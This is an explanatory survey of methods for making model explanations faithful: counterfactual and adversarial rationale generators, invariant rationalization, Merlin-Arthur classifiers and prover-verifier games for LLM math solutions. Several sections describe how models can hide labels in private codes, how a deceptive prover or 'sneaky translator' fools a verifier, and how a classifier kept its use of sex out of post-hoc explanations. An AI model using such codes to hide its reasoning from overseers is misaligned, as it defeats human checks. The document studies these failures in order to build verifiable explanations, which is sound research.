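Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, train generators to select evidence for every label, including the wrong one. Three players handle the label "positive". A factual generator reads positive reviews and selects words that support "positive". A counterfactual generator reads negative reviews and also selects words that support "positive". A discriminator receives one of these rationales and outputs the probability d that it came from the factual generator. Three more players do the same for "negative".

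For equally common labels, the discriminator maximizes

average of log d(factual rationale) + average of log(1 − d(counterfactual rationale))

and both generators train to raise d on their own rationales. The factual generator and the discriminator therefore have compatible goals, and the counterfactual generator works against both.

A punctuation code fails in this game because the counterfactual generator can copy it. Suppose every review contains a full stop, while "lovely" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the factual generator selects full stops, the counterfactual generator can select them equally often, and the discriminator can only guess. If the factual generator instead selects "lovely" wherever it occurs, the counterfactual generator can do the same in only 5% of negative reviews, so a discriminator that receives "lovely" can be right six times out of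 seven.

More generally, the best the counterfactual generator can do with a given word is to select it at a rate of

min(rate at which the factual generator selects it, rate at which it occurs in reviews with the other label)

so the factual generator gains only from words that are more common under its own label. Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case. Texts have no word order, words occur independently of each other once the label is known, the generators select each word independently, and the discriminator plays optimally.

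Wäldchen and colleagues object that words in real texts are not independent, and that a word's importance depends on the words around it. They also note that the theorem does not measure how informative the rationales are when the players are imperfect, as trained networks always are.

These objections to the theorem are fair, but copying doesn't require independence. For example, this opponent catches the code that uses "The", which the complement predictor misses. The factual generator for "positive" would send "good" from "always good" and "The … bad" from "never bad". The counterfactual generator can find the same words in the two negative reviews, "never good" and "always bad", so the discriminator can only guess. The counterfactual generator can't copy "always good" or "never bad", because neither phrase occurs in a negative review.

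In the experiments, a single network served as both generators for each label and took the true label as an extra input. On new reviews, where the label is unknown, the system always uses the factual setting and gives the reader one selection in favor of "positive" and another in favor of "negative".

The researchers tested this on Amazon reviews that list pros and cons separately, with about 20% of the words selected. When the selection supported the true label, F1 was 43.6 for books and 46.4 for electronics, compared with 29.5 and 31.3 for the 2016 design. On beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, F1 rose from 56.2 to 59.9 for appearance and from 47.5 to 50.9 for palate, but fell from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma.

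Chang and colleagues suspect that the results for aroma were poor because the annotated passages often contain both praise and criticism. A system that selects evidence for one label finds only part of such a passage and fills the rest of its quota with words about other aspects. The test seems as much at fault as the method. Chang and colleagues also tried several settings for every method and reported the best result on the annotated reviews, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

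They also asked people online to guess the sentiment from the selections. In one review with a positive appearance rating, the selection against the true label was "really light body like water", which described how the beer felt in the mouth. For the three beer aspects, such selections led people to the wrong sentiment between 59% and 69% of the time. The counterfactual generator is trained to mislead in this way. Someone who received only one of the two selections could therefore easily be misled, even though every word in it came from the review and kept its ordinary meaning.

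### Comparing sources of data

Copying helps against codes, but not much against spurious correlations in the reviews themselves. If praise for the taste is more common in reviews with a good appearance rating, the counterfactual generator can't fully match it, and the factual generator gains from selecting it.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, deal with this by dividing the data into environments, such as reviews of different brands. They assume that the real evidence has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a spurious correlation may be stronger in some than in others. One predictor sees only the rationale and has a loss of L_i. A second sees the rationale and the environment, and has a loss of L_e. The generator minimizes

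L_i + λ · max(L_i − L_e, 0)

This is one of two suggested versions. The generator cooperates with the first predictor and opposes the second. If knowing the environment helps the second predictor, the relation between rationale and label must differ between environments, and the generator is penalized.

Their example has three features, each either good or bad: a reviewer's comments on a beer's smell, on its palate and on the beer overall. The label is the smell rating. The smell comments influence the rating, the rating influences the overall comments, and the palate comments are only correlated with both. In the first environment, each feature matches the rating 90% of the time, so maximizing mutual information does not favor the smell comments.

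In the second environment, the only change is that 60% of the smell descriptions are good instead of 50%. A good description still goes with a good rating 90% of the time. But because good ratings have become more common, a good overall summary now goes with a good rating 92.6% of the time, and a bad summary with a bad rating 86.7%.

If both environments are equally large, knowing the environment lowers an ideal predictor's loss on the overall summary by only about 0.0012. In the combined data, the summary also predicts the rating better than the smell description does, by almost the same amount. The generator's loss is therefore lower with the smell description only if λ is about 1 or more, and even then two real neural networks might not estimate the losses accurately enough to show this.

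In the first experiment, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of film reviews as a clue to the label. The clue was right 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other, but it was usually wrong in the test data. For a predictor that reads only the added mark, knowing which half of the training data a review came from lowers the ideal loss by about 0.03, nearly 30 times as much as in the example.

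| Method | Test reviews in which the rationale included the added mark | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 78.24% | 72.25% |
| Invariant rationalization | 0% | 87.05% |
| Classifier with the full text | | 78.00% |

The invariant method even did better than the classifier with the full text, which had learned to use the clue as well.

The complement predictor would be harmful here because it would use the mark if the generator left it out, and the gap term would then push the generator to include it. Chang and colleagues were so sure of this failure that they didn't test for it. Comprehensiveness requires a rationale to include everything that predicts the label, including the predictive words that invariance excludes because their relation to the label varies.

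Invariance does not prevent private codes. The first-word, last-word code works equally well for every brand of beer. Both predictors have a loss of zero, so there is no difference between their losses and the generator receives no penalty. A method that compares sources can only find patterns whose meaning changes from one source to another.

The second experiment used beer reviews whose ratings for different aspects were especially strongly correlated. This table gives F1 scores for 20-word rationales.

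| Aspect | 2016 design | With complement predictor | Invariant rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

Accuracy would not have revealed these large improvements. For appearance, the system with the complement predictor had the highest validation accuracy of the three, 82.6%, although its rationales were mostly about something else. With rationales of 10 words, the complement predictor was slightly ahead on aroma, at 32.6 against 32.4. In a separate test, people who saw only the rationales correctly identified the aspect most often when the rationales came from the invariant method.

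However, the researchers gave the method favorable conditions. They made the environments by measuring how well the ratings of other aspects predicted the target rating, so they already knew which correlation to remove. They also chose the settings for all three methods using validation reviews in which that correlation was weaker. Someone who doesn't know the spurious correlation has to use groups already in the data, such as brands, and hope that the correlation varies between them. The method can't detect a correlation that is equally strong in every group.

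Chang and colleagues also prove that the causal feature gives the lowest loss in the worst possible new environment. The proof assumes the causal structure of their example, unlimited data, a sufficiently powerful predictor and perfect training, so it supports the choice of objective more than it supports any particular trained system.

### An attacker that looks for misleading patterns

Liu and colleagues designed their attacker for correlations that the generator creates by selecting differently for different labels. The attacker reads a full review and selects some of its words, as a generator does, but it trains to make the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor trains on two goals at once:

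1. Predict the correct label from the generator's rationale.
2. Give both labels a probability of 50% when it receives the attacker's selection.

The second goal affects the generator only indirectly, through what the predictor learns.

In the earlier example with 1,000 reviews, the generator kept a full stop in 400 of 500 positive reviews and 100 of 500 negative ones, so the predictor learned that a full stop means "positive" with a probability of 80%. The attacker can respond by selecting a full stop from each of the 500 negative reviews. Suppose the predictor then fits both sets of full stops equally, with a target of 50% for the attacker's. The best probability it can give is

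(400 × 1 + 100 × 0 + 500 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.65

so the full stop is already much weaker evidence. The generator gains less from selecting full stops in positive reviews, and more from selecting words that the attacker can't find in negative ones.

Like the counterfactual generator, the attacker exploits patterns that can be selected from reviews with either label. It can mislead a predictor that relies on the first-word, last-word code by selecting the word at the wrong end of a review. It can also send "The … bad" from "The acting is always bad", and the predictor would classify those words as a positive review.

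Reviews with mixed sentiment are a problem for this method. A negative review might praise the foam before complaining about everything else. The attacker can select the praise, which is real evidence rather than a trivial pattern, and training then pushes the predictor to be undecided about it. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor will still give positive evidence at least a 75% probability of being positive, assuming that real positive evidence appears at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones.

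It's easy to see where this number comes from. Let a be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain phrase of praise, and b the share of negative reviews that do. If the labels are balanced, the generator sends the phrase from every positive review that has it, and the attacker sends it from every negative one, the predictor's best probability is

(a + 0.5b) / (a + b)

which is 0.75 when a and b are equal and higher when b is smaller. It stays above 0.5 even when b is larger than a. In this simple case, then, mixed reviews make the predictor less confident without reversing its answers. But the same calculation shows that the attacker won't remove a spurious correlation that exists in the reviews. If praise for the taste is more common in reviews with a good appearance rating, the predictor can go on treating it as evidence.

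Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacker's selection made the predictor give the wrong label. They first trained an attacker alongside the 2016 design without giving the predictor its second goal, and the attacker succeeded very often on all three beer aspects. When the predictor also trained on the second goal, the success rate stayed near 50%, the rate random answers would give.

The first result fits their theory, but an attacker could also succeed by selecting real criticism from positive reviews and real praise from negative ones. A high success rate doesn't show which happened. The second result is close to the predictor's second training objective, which was to be undecided about this particular attacker's selections. A stricter test would freeze the predictor and train a new attacker against it, to see whether other misleading patterns remain.

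Overlap with the words that annotators marked is more independent evidence. Adding the attacker raised the 2016 design's F1 in all nine beer-review settings (three aspects, each at three lengths), by 0.9 to 9.0 points with a median of 4.1. The largest gain, from 48.8 to 57.8, was for appearance with about 10% of the words selected. F1 for hotel service rose more, from 33.5 to 47.1, but the lower score comes from an earlier paper and not from a new run. Liu and colleagues also added the attacker to a stronger design, in which the generator and the predictor share part of their network, and F1 rose by 0.2 to 6.9 points over the beer and hotel reviews.

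All the text experiments used a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Liu and colleagues argue that consistent gains over 12 settings make luck an unlikely explanation. This reasonably supports the claim that the attacker helps on average, but it doesn't show that any single gain is reliable. They used five seeds on two graph datasets, where the attacker raised F1 from 36.4 to 40.0 and from 43.2 to 44.6. Both gains were smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the 2016 design, which was 3.8 points on the first dataset and 3.6 on the second. If results on reviews vary as much, several of the smaller improvements could disappear with another seed.

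The annotated beer reviews are also almost all positive. For appearance, 923 are positive and 13 are negative, so the improvement from 48.8 to 57.8 is almost no evidence of how well the method explains negative reviews.

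## A verifier that faces a helpful and a deceptive prover

If an opponent can't mislead a predictor, the predictor probably relies on something that is hard to find in inputs with the other label. Wäldchen and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. They measure two error rates on test data and, under certain assumptions, use them to calculate a lower bound on how informative the rationales are. The game is named after the Merlin-Arthur protocol in computer science, in which a verifier with limited computing power checks proofs from a powerful prover that it can't trust.

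Merlin is the generator, Arthur is the predictor and Morgana is the opponent. Merlin reads the full input and selects a few features, such as words or pixels, that lead Arthur to the right class. Morgana also reads the full input, but selects features that lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur receives one selection at a time without learning who sent it, and may answer "don't know".

Completeness is the share of inputs for which Arthur names the right class when shown Merlin's selection. Soundness is the share for which Morgana's selection fails to make Arthur name the wrong class, so an answer of "don't know" counts toward soundness. Neither rate means much alone, because an Arthur that always abstains has a soundness of 100% and a completeness of zero.

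Arthur's loss for one input combines the two goals:

(1 − γ) · (−log m) + γ · (−log n)

Here m is the probability that Arthur gives to the right class after receiving Merlin's selection, and n is the combined probability of the right class and "don't know" after receiving Morgana's. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. Training repeats these steps:

1. Merlin and Morgana each select features from the same inputs.
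2. Arthur's parameters change to lower the combined loss.
3. Merlin's parameters change to lower −log m, and Morgana's to raise −log n.
4. After a pass through the data, Arthur also trains on the full inputs.

Merlin and Morgana can be search procedures instead of neural networks. They then look for the best selection for each input separately, and step 3 is unnecessary.

### The punctuation code against Morgana

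Suppose Merlin uses the punctuation code from the signalling game, with a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. An Arthur trained only with Merlin is right every time. But every review contains both marks, so Morgana can send the full stop from a negative review, and Arthur will answer "positive". She can also send the comma from any positive review to make him answer "negative", so soundness is zero.

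Once Arthur also trains against Morgana, half of the full stops come from positive reviews through Merlin and half from negative reviews through Morgana, and Arthur cannot tell them apart. The loss is then lowest if Arthur gives "positive" a probability of 1 − γ after a full stop. With γ = 0.75, that is 0.25, and the other 0.75 can go to "don't know". Merlin's loss has risen from 0 to −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, so Merlin gains by sending something better. In a real review, that might be "pretty gross", which Morgana will rarely find in a review that praises the beer's appearance.

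Chang and colleagues' counterfactual generator defeats the code in much the same way. Wäldchen and colleagues add the option to abstain and a guarantee that doesn't assume perfect players or independent words.

### From error rates to informative features

The guarantee is about the precision of a selected feature, which is the share of all inputs containing the feature that have the same label as the input it came from. This is different from precision as agreement with annotators. If "pretty gross" occurs in 100 reviews and 95 of them are negative, its precision is 0.95 when Merlin selects it from a negative review. If every review contains a full stop and the labels are balanced, the full stop has a precision of 0.5. Precision is calculated over all reviews containing the feature, including those where Merlin would have selected something else, so a private code can't raise it. Precision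 therefore tests whether rationales are faithful to the relation between reviews and ratings.

Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails with Merlin's selections, and ε_s the rate at which Morgana makes Arthur name the wrong class, each for whichever class is worse. Wäldchen and colleagues prove, for two classes and labels that the full input determines, that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

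B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. The other two quantities are the asymmetric feature correlation κ, which describes the data, and Morgana's relative success rate α. With balanced classes and both error rates at 5%, the guarantee depends heavily on them:

| κ | α | Guaranteed average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
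| 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

An average precision of 0.90 means that the features carry, on average, at least 0.53 bits of information about a balanced label, and that the selected feature has a precision of at least 0.75 for at least 60% of inputs. The last row is uninformative, since even a full stop has a precision of 0.5.

### Fish and fruit

The asymmetric feature correlation accounts for a loophole that Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with 14 images. In class A, six images each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In class B, six images each show a different one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish.

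Each fish appears once in class A and once in class B, so it has a precision of only 0.5. Merlin can still show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur can answer accordingly. This fails only on the two crowded images, where Merlin has nothing suitable to show and Morgana has plenty. Both error rates are therefore 1/7, although every selected feature is uninformative. (The same strategy would also get past a complement predictor on all but those two images.)

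κ compares how concentrated the fish are in the two classes. A particular fish appears in one of the six class A images that contain fish, and in the only class B image that does. The ratio is 1 to 1/6, so κ = 6. The formula then guarantees a precision of at least 0.36, which is consistent with the true value of 0.5. Assuming κ = 1 would give a false guarantee of at least 0.71.

Without the two crowded images, a fish always means class A and a fruit always means class B. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If Arthur fails on only a share ε of the data even against the strongest possible Morgana, then Merlin's features completely determine the label on the rest.

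Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. It can't exceed the number of features in one input, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, that limit grows exponentially with the size of the image. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find and exploit such patterns where they exist. This seems plausible, particularly because the strategy would have to work on new data, but the guarantee still depends on something that nobody has measured.

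### When Morgana is weaker than Merlin

Morgana's relative success rate compares the two provers on inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully. For each class, it is how often Morgana convinces Arthur with such inputs from the wrong class, divided by how often Merlin convinces him with such inputs from the right class. The smaller of the two ratios is α.

Suppose Merlin uses the punctuation code, and Morgana is badly trained and sends the misleading mark from only 2% of reviews. Merlin always succeeds, so α is 0.02. With γ = 0.75, Arthur's best probability for "positive" after a full stop is about 0.94, so Merlin and Arthur keep using the code. Completeness is 100% and soundness is 98%, which looks excellent. If an evaluator assumed that α was 1, the formula would guarantee a precision of 0.98. With the correct α (and κ = 1, since every review contains both marks), it guarantees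 only 0.5, which is the precision of a full stop.

Giving both provers the same computing power doesn't always solve this. In another constructed example, images in one class have only a few nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each has a partner in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin sends the few nonzero pixels, and Arthur checks their sum. To send the same pixels from the partner image, Morgana has to find a small set with the right sum among all of that image's pixels, a problem with no known fast general method. Arthur can classify every image correctly and Morgana almost never succeeds, even though the pixels carry no information about the class.

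Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in real data. They suggest that an auditor could use its own Morgana to test a company's hiring classifier, but acknowledge that this depends on the auditor's Morgana being as powerful as the company's Merlin. A company with a large computing budget might therefore pass an audit that it would have failed with a better-equipped auditor.

### Digits and census records

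The first experiments used MNIST, restricted to pairs of digits such as 2 and 4. The researchers estimated the true precision by checking which other images contained the pixels Merlin selected. For example, all 13 images that shared the pixels selected from one image of a 4 were also 4s.

The calculated guarantee always stayed below the measured precision, as expected if κ and α are moderate. It was close to the measured precision for large selections but far below it for very small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on classifying one of the two digits and the formula uses the worse-performing class. This supports the assumptions for a very simple dataset, where small features recur often enough to check.

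One test used five digits and removed Morgana. Arthur's error stayed low even when the selected pixels carried little information about the digit, so the choice of pixels was conveying the class. With Morgana present, the error rose for small selections. This loss of accuracy is desirable because a few pixels don't contain enough evidence to identify the digit.

The second set of experiments was based on a hypothetical employer that hires only men and wants to hide it. Arthur had to identify a person's sex from census records, but Merlin could send him only one attribute, and a penalty discouraged Merlin from sending "sex" itself. The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship, which nearly reveal a person's sex.

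| Weight on Morgana, γ | Penalty for sending "sex" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Merlin sent "sex", and Arthur discriminated successfully |
| 0 | 3.5 | Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Merlin sent "sex" despite the penalty |
| 0.67 | 10 | Merlin hid "sex", and accuracy fell to 45% |

The second row shows a private code, in which the choice of attribute conveys the person's sex. Morgana can defeat it by sending a man's working hours or a woman's education. The last two rows show that the employer could no longer discriminate without revealing it.

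For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks to discriminate while keeping "sex" out of their post-hoc explanations. This worked against all six explanation methods they tried. The networks were about 98% accurate, compared with 75% for a network without access to "sex", so they evidently used "sex" even though the explanations gave it little weight.

When the researchers put marital status and relationship back, Merlin mostly sent "relationship", and Arthur reached 71% accuracy even with the high penalty and Morgana present. The guarantee allows this because a person's relationship status is informative about their sex. Someone still has to judge whether basing a decision on that attribute is discrimination.

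### Playing the game with concepts

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to concepts instead of pixels, because selections of pixels are hard for people to read and the game trains poorly on large images. A pretrained network, which stays fixed during the game, first converts an image into a list of concept scores. Merlin and Morgana each select a few scores, and Arthur classifies the image from one selection or abstains.

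For photographs, the concepts are the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, scores how well each phrase matches the image. Each prover then selects 32 of these scores. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, a different network supplies 64 features, and each prover selects 12 of them.

The researchers used three sets of photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, and COCOLogic has classes that follow logical rules about the objects shown. The two CLEVR-Hans datasets contain the generated scenes, sorted into three or seven classes by rules such as "a small cube and a small metal sphere".

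| Dataset | Ordinary image classifier | Game with pixels | Game with concepts | Soundness with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.87% | 96.59% | 98.92% | 100.00% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.71% | 97.61% | 97.89% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.45% | 15.27% | 83.32% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.01% | 35.06% | 67.04% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 65.80% | 42.57% | 75.42% | 97.87% |

The first three columns of percentages are accuracies. Concepts clearly make the game workable on photographs, and training on ImageNet-1k took about five hours instead of three days. But much of the accuracy probably comes from CLIP. Before the game began, Arthur trained on all 10,000 scores and reached 85.96% on CIFAR-100 and 77.07% on ImageNet-1k. Restricting Arthur to 32 scores and adding the provers lowered these accuracies by 2.6 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

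A verifier can also reach high soundness without classifying well. The game with pixels had a soundness of 96.31% on CIFAR-100 but classified only 15% of images correctly. Morgana does improve soundness, though. When Turan and colleagues set γ to zero, accuracy stayed high but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet-1k.

They also tested shortcuts, which are spurious correlations that help in training but are absent from the test. In the altered CLEVR-Hans training data, for instance, gray cubes are correlated with one class. They mixed in varying shares of clean images without the shortcut and compared the game with a nonlinear classifier that uses the same concepts but has no provers. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

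| Clean images in training | CLEVR-Hans3, no provers | CLEVR-Hans3, with provers | CLEVR-Hans7, no provers | CLEVR-Hans7, with provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.04% | 94.21% | 90.69% | 92.23% |
| 1% | 94.84% | 97.11% | 92.65% | 94.68% |
| 5% | 96.13% | 98.88% | 95.19% | 96.24% |
| 20% | 98.09% | 98.82% | 97.00% | 97.74% |

The game helped in every setting with some clean images, even when there were only 105 of them. Without any clean images, it did slightly worse on CLEVR-Hans3. This makes sense if Morgana needs images in which the shortcut appears with a different class. A few clean images provide them, and Morgana can use the shortcut to mislead Arthur until he stops relying on it.

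The selected concepts are often easy to understand. For images of cowboy hats, the five that Merlin selected most often were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For candles, they included "candle" and "advent", but also "yen". Turan and colleagues chose these classes as illustrations and don't claim that all 1,000 classes are as clear.

They call a selection faithful if it lets Arthur classify correctly, Morgana can't counter it, and it meets the assumptions about κ and α. They state that this isn't a causal guarantee. They didn't calculate the precision guarantee, because the exact combination of 32 scores almost never recurs in another photograph. Their soundness figures apply to the particular Morgana network they trained, so a separate search for misleading concepts in each test image would be a stricter test.

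CLIP creates another gap between the explanation and the decision, because the reader sees one word while Arthur receives a score. CLIP computes every score from the whole image, so a high score for "boots" doesn't prove that the image contains boots. Arthur might be relying on a desert background that often accompanies them.

### Written solutions to math problems

Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021 to train models whose answers a verifier can check. In their first games, the prover always tried to prove that the answer to a yes-or-no question was "yes", even when it was "no", and the verifier had to learn which proofs to accept. Merlin-Arthur classifiers are a version of this game with two provers, one that helps the verifier and one that tries to deceive it.

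Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models that solve grade-school math problems. The prover writes a full solution, and the verifier estimates the probability that its answer is correct. They found a conflict between accuracy and legibility. A model trained only for correctness solved about 80% of the problems, while the model trained in the game solved about 60%, a difference they called a "legibility tax".

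Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this tax by dividing the work. They first train a solver only for correct answers and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's solution for a smaller verifier, in one of two roles:

- The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing.
- The sneaky translator receives the true answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one.

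The verifier trains to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A reassuring tone or tidy layout is a poor signal because the sneaky translator can copy either.

Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter model for the solver and the translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained in their version of the older game was right 22.3% of the time. They note that this prover did no reasoning before it wrote its proof, which could explain a large part of the difference. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

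The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily. Their definition of checkability doesn't guarantee that people can. It requires a verifier that accepts the prover's correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones. A verifier that can solve every problem alone meets this requirement whatever reasoning the solution contains, because it only has to look at the final answer. In the Merlin-Arthur game, Arthur can't do this because Arthur receives only the selected features.

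### Checkable solutions and the reasoning behind an answer

Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which was true of 99.8% of the test problems. This is a much weaker standard than requiring the translation to reflect how the solver reached its answer.

Suppose a pub orders 15 cases of 12 bottles, and the question is how many bottles that makes. The translator writes that ten cases hold 120 bottles, five cases hold 60, and the total is 180. Anyone can check each step. But the solver may have multiplied in a different way, recalled the answer from a similar problem, or made two mistakes that canceled out. The translator would earn the same reward regardless, because the reward depends on the final answer and the verifier's score, not on whether the translator's steps match the solver's.

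A faithful account can likewise be impossible to check. If the solver guessed and reports that it guessed, the report is accurate but gives no reason to accept the answer.

The pub's owner only needs the number of bottles, so the translated solution is good enough. Someone deciding whether to use the solver for next month's orders needs to know whether it will be right again. If two mistakes happened to cancel out this time, the next answer may be wrong, and a correct proof that the answer is 180 would not reveal those mistakes.

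## Preventing private codes without an opponent

A private code develops only if the generator is rewarded for sending it and the predictor learns to read it. An opponent can penalize the code, but only if the opponent is strong enough. Of the methods that don't use an opponent, some stop rewarding the generator for a code, some keep the predictor from learning one, and some only make codes harder to establish.

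### Training the models separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, remove the reward. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train a support model to predict the label from the full text.
2. Score each word by the support model's attention weights or gradients, and extract either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring run of adjacent words.
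3. Train a new classifier on the extracted words alone.

The classifier's errors never influence the first two steps. Even if the classifier would do better with a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative", training does not reward the extractor for selecting them.

The table compares FRESH with the 2016 design, both using BERT. Each score is the F1 for the predicted labels, averaged over the classes, and comes from the best variant of that method.

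| Task | Words kept | Full text | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topics of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The comparison slightly favors FRESH because it had four variants to choose from and the 2016 design had two. Joint training was also much less reliable. On the film-review sentences, the 2016 design scored from 0.47 to 0.84 over five random seeds, while FRESH with attention weights stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

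Jain and colleagues also asked people to predict the labels from the extracted words, because high scores don't show that those words are good reasons. When people saw adjacent words from whole film reviews, they were right 92% of the time if the words came from FRESH, 88% if they came from the 2016 design and 84% if they were a random excerpt. On the questions about a passage, people were right 69%, 57% and 65% of the time. FRESH did best on both tasks, but a random excerpt was nearly as useful for the questions.

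### Leaks in a separate pipeline

FRESH can still leak the label, because the support model reads the whole text before the extractor selects anything. BERT can move information between positions, so the support model might combine information from the rest of the review at a full stop, which would then get a high importance score. If this happens more often in positive reviews, the extractor will keep more full stops from them, and the final classifier can learn to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review.

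Jethani and colleagues raise this problem with a test that retrains a model on selected features. If the selections encode predictions, the retrained model can learn the code. The objection also applies to FRESH, because its final classifier is trained on selected features.

Separate training does keep the models from reinforcing a private code. In joint training, a slight imbalance in the full stops can grow because it helps both models. In FRESH, the imbalance stays at whatever level the support model happened to produce. This is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations contain no private code.

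People who build the system can bring back some of the reward. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) found that FRESH's performance depends on the method that scores the words. With one method, the classifier scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.9 for a model given the full text. Someone who tries ten scoring methods and keeps the one with the most accurate classifier might be choosing the method that leaks most.

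### Training the predictor on random selections

REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues propose, keeps the predictor from learning the code at all. The two models have different objectives:

predictor minimizes: average of −log p(label | randomly kept features)

selector minimizes: average of −log p(label | selected features) + λ · number of selected features

While the predictor trains, a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature. The mask is therefore independent of the label, and the predictor can't learn anything from which features are missing. If the labels are balanced and every review contains a full stop, the predictor learns to give both labels a probability of one half when it sees only a full stop. A selector that sends only a full stop then gets a loss of 0.69, and it has to send features that help predict the label to do better.

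The predictor can train first, or the two models can update side by side, as in the main experiments. Both versions gave similar results. In either version, the selector's choices must never enter the predictor's training.

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and a control that trains jointly but otherwise uses the same optimization as REAL-X. The first two rows of the table come from the first artificial dataset with a switch feature.

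| Measure | REAL-X | Joint control | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features found | 98.4% | 84.7% | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| Selected features that were irrelevant | 10.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 22.0% |
| Digits: accuracy of the method's own predictor | 93.8% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| Digits: accuracy of an independent evaluator | 86.7% | 56.9% | 50.3% | 11.4% |
| Chest X-rays: average rank from radiologists (1 is best) | 1.08 | 2.29 | 2.85 | 3.57 |

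REAL-X selected the switch feature for every input in all three artificial datasets, while the joint control selected it for 35%, 25% and 27% of inputs. Since the control uses the same optimization method as REAL-X, the difference almost certainly comes from how the predictor is trained.

The fourth row somewhat favors REAL-X because the independent evaluator also trained on random selections, so REAL-X's selector had practically been trained to do well on this test. Two radiologists, who had no such connection to REAL-X, looked at 50 X-rays and ranked the methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. Their ranking is strong evidence that the selections were useful to experts, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

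REAL-X doesn't prevent one-sided selection. Its selector can work out the rating from the full text and send only the words that support it, as the disguised system that Zheng and colleagues describe can. If the review also contained evidence for the other rating, neither the predictor nor a human reader would see it.

### Filling the gaps with random values

Hide&Seek, from Ellinson and colleagues, returns to joint training but changes what the predictor receives in place of an unselected feature. In the café example, an unselected temperature was always replaced with zero, so zero could mean "warm". Hide&Seek instead replaces it with the temperature of a randomly chosen day.

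Hide&Seek also makes the choice gradual, which gives it ordinary gradients. For each feature, the selector outputs a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

m · real value + (1 − m) · random value

Suppose it is 26°C, the selector sets m to 0.1, and the random day was 8°C. The predictor receives 0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.8°C, which looks like a cold day.

This makes the old code unreliable. In a simple case, the selector keeps the temperature on cold days and fully replaces it on warm ones, and nothing else reveals the weather. If 60% of days are warm, 40% of the replacement values are cold. The predictor then receives a cold temperature on a warm day on 24% of all days (0.6 × 0.4), which never happened when the blank was zero.

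The gradual mask has its own drawback. Hide&Seek counts a feature as important only if its mask value exceeds 0.5, so the explanation omits a feature at 0.4, even though the feature's real value makes up 40% of the predictor's input for that feature.

### Whether random values rule out leaks

When features are correlated, the predictor can detect that a value is a random replacement. Suppose the café sells 80 iced coffees on a hot day and the selector replaces the temperature with 2°C. No real day combines 2°C with 80 iced coffees, so the predictor could detect that the temperature is a replacement. If the selector replaces only warm temperatures, the replacement then reveals that the day was warm.

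Drawing the temperature from days with similar sales would avoid such odd combinations. If S stands for the selected features, the distribution of the predictor's input is

p(selected values) · p(replacement values | selected values)

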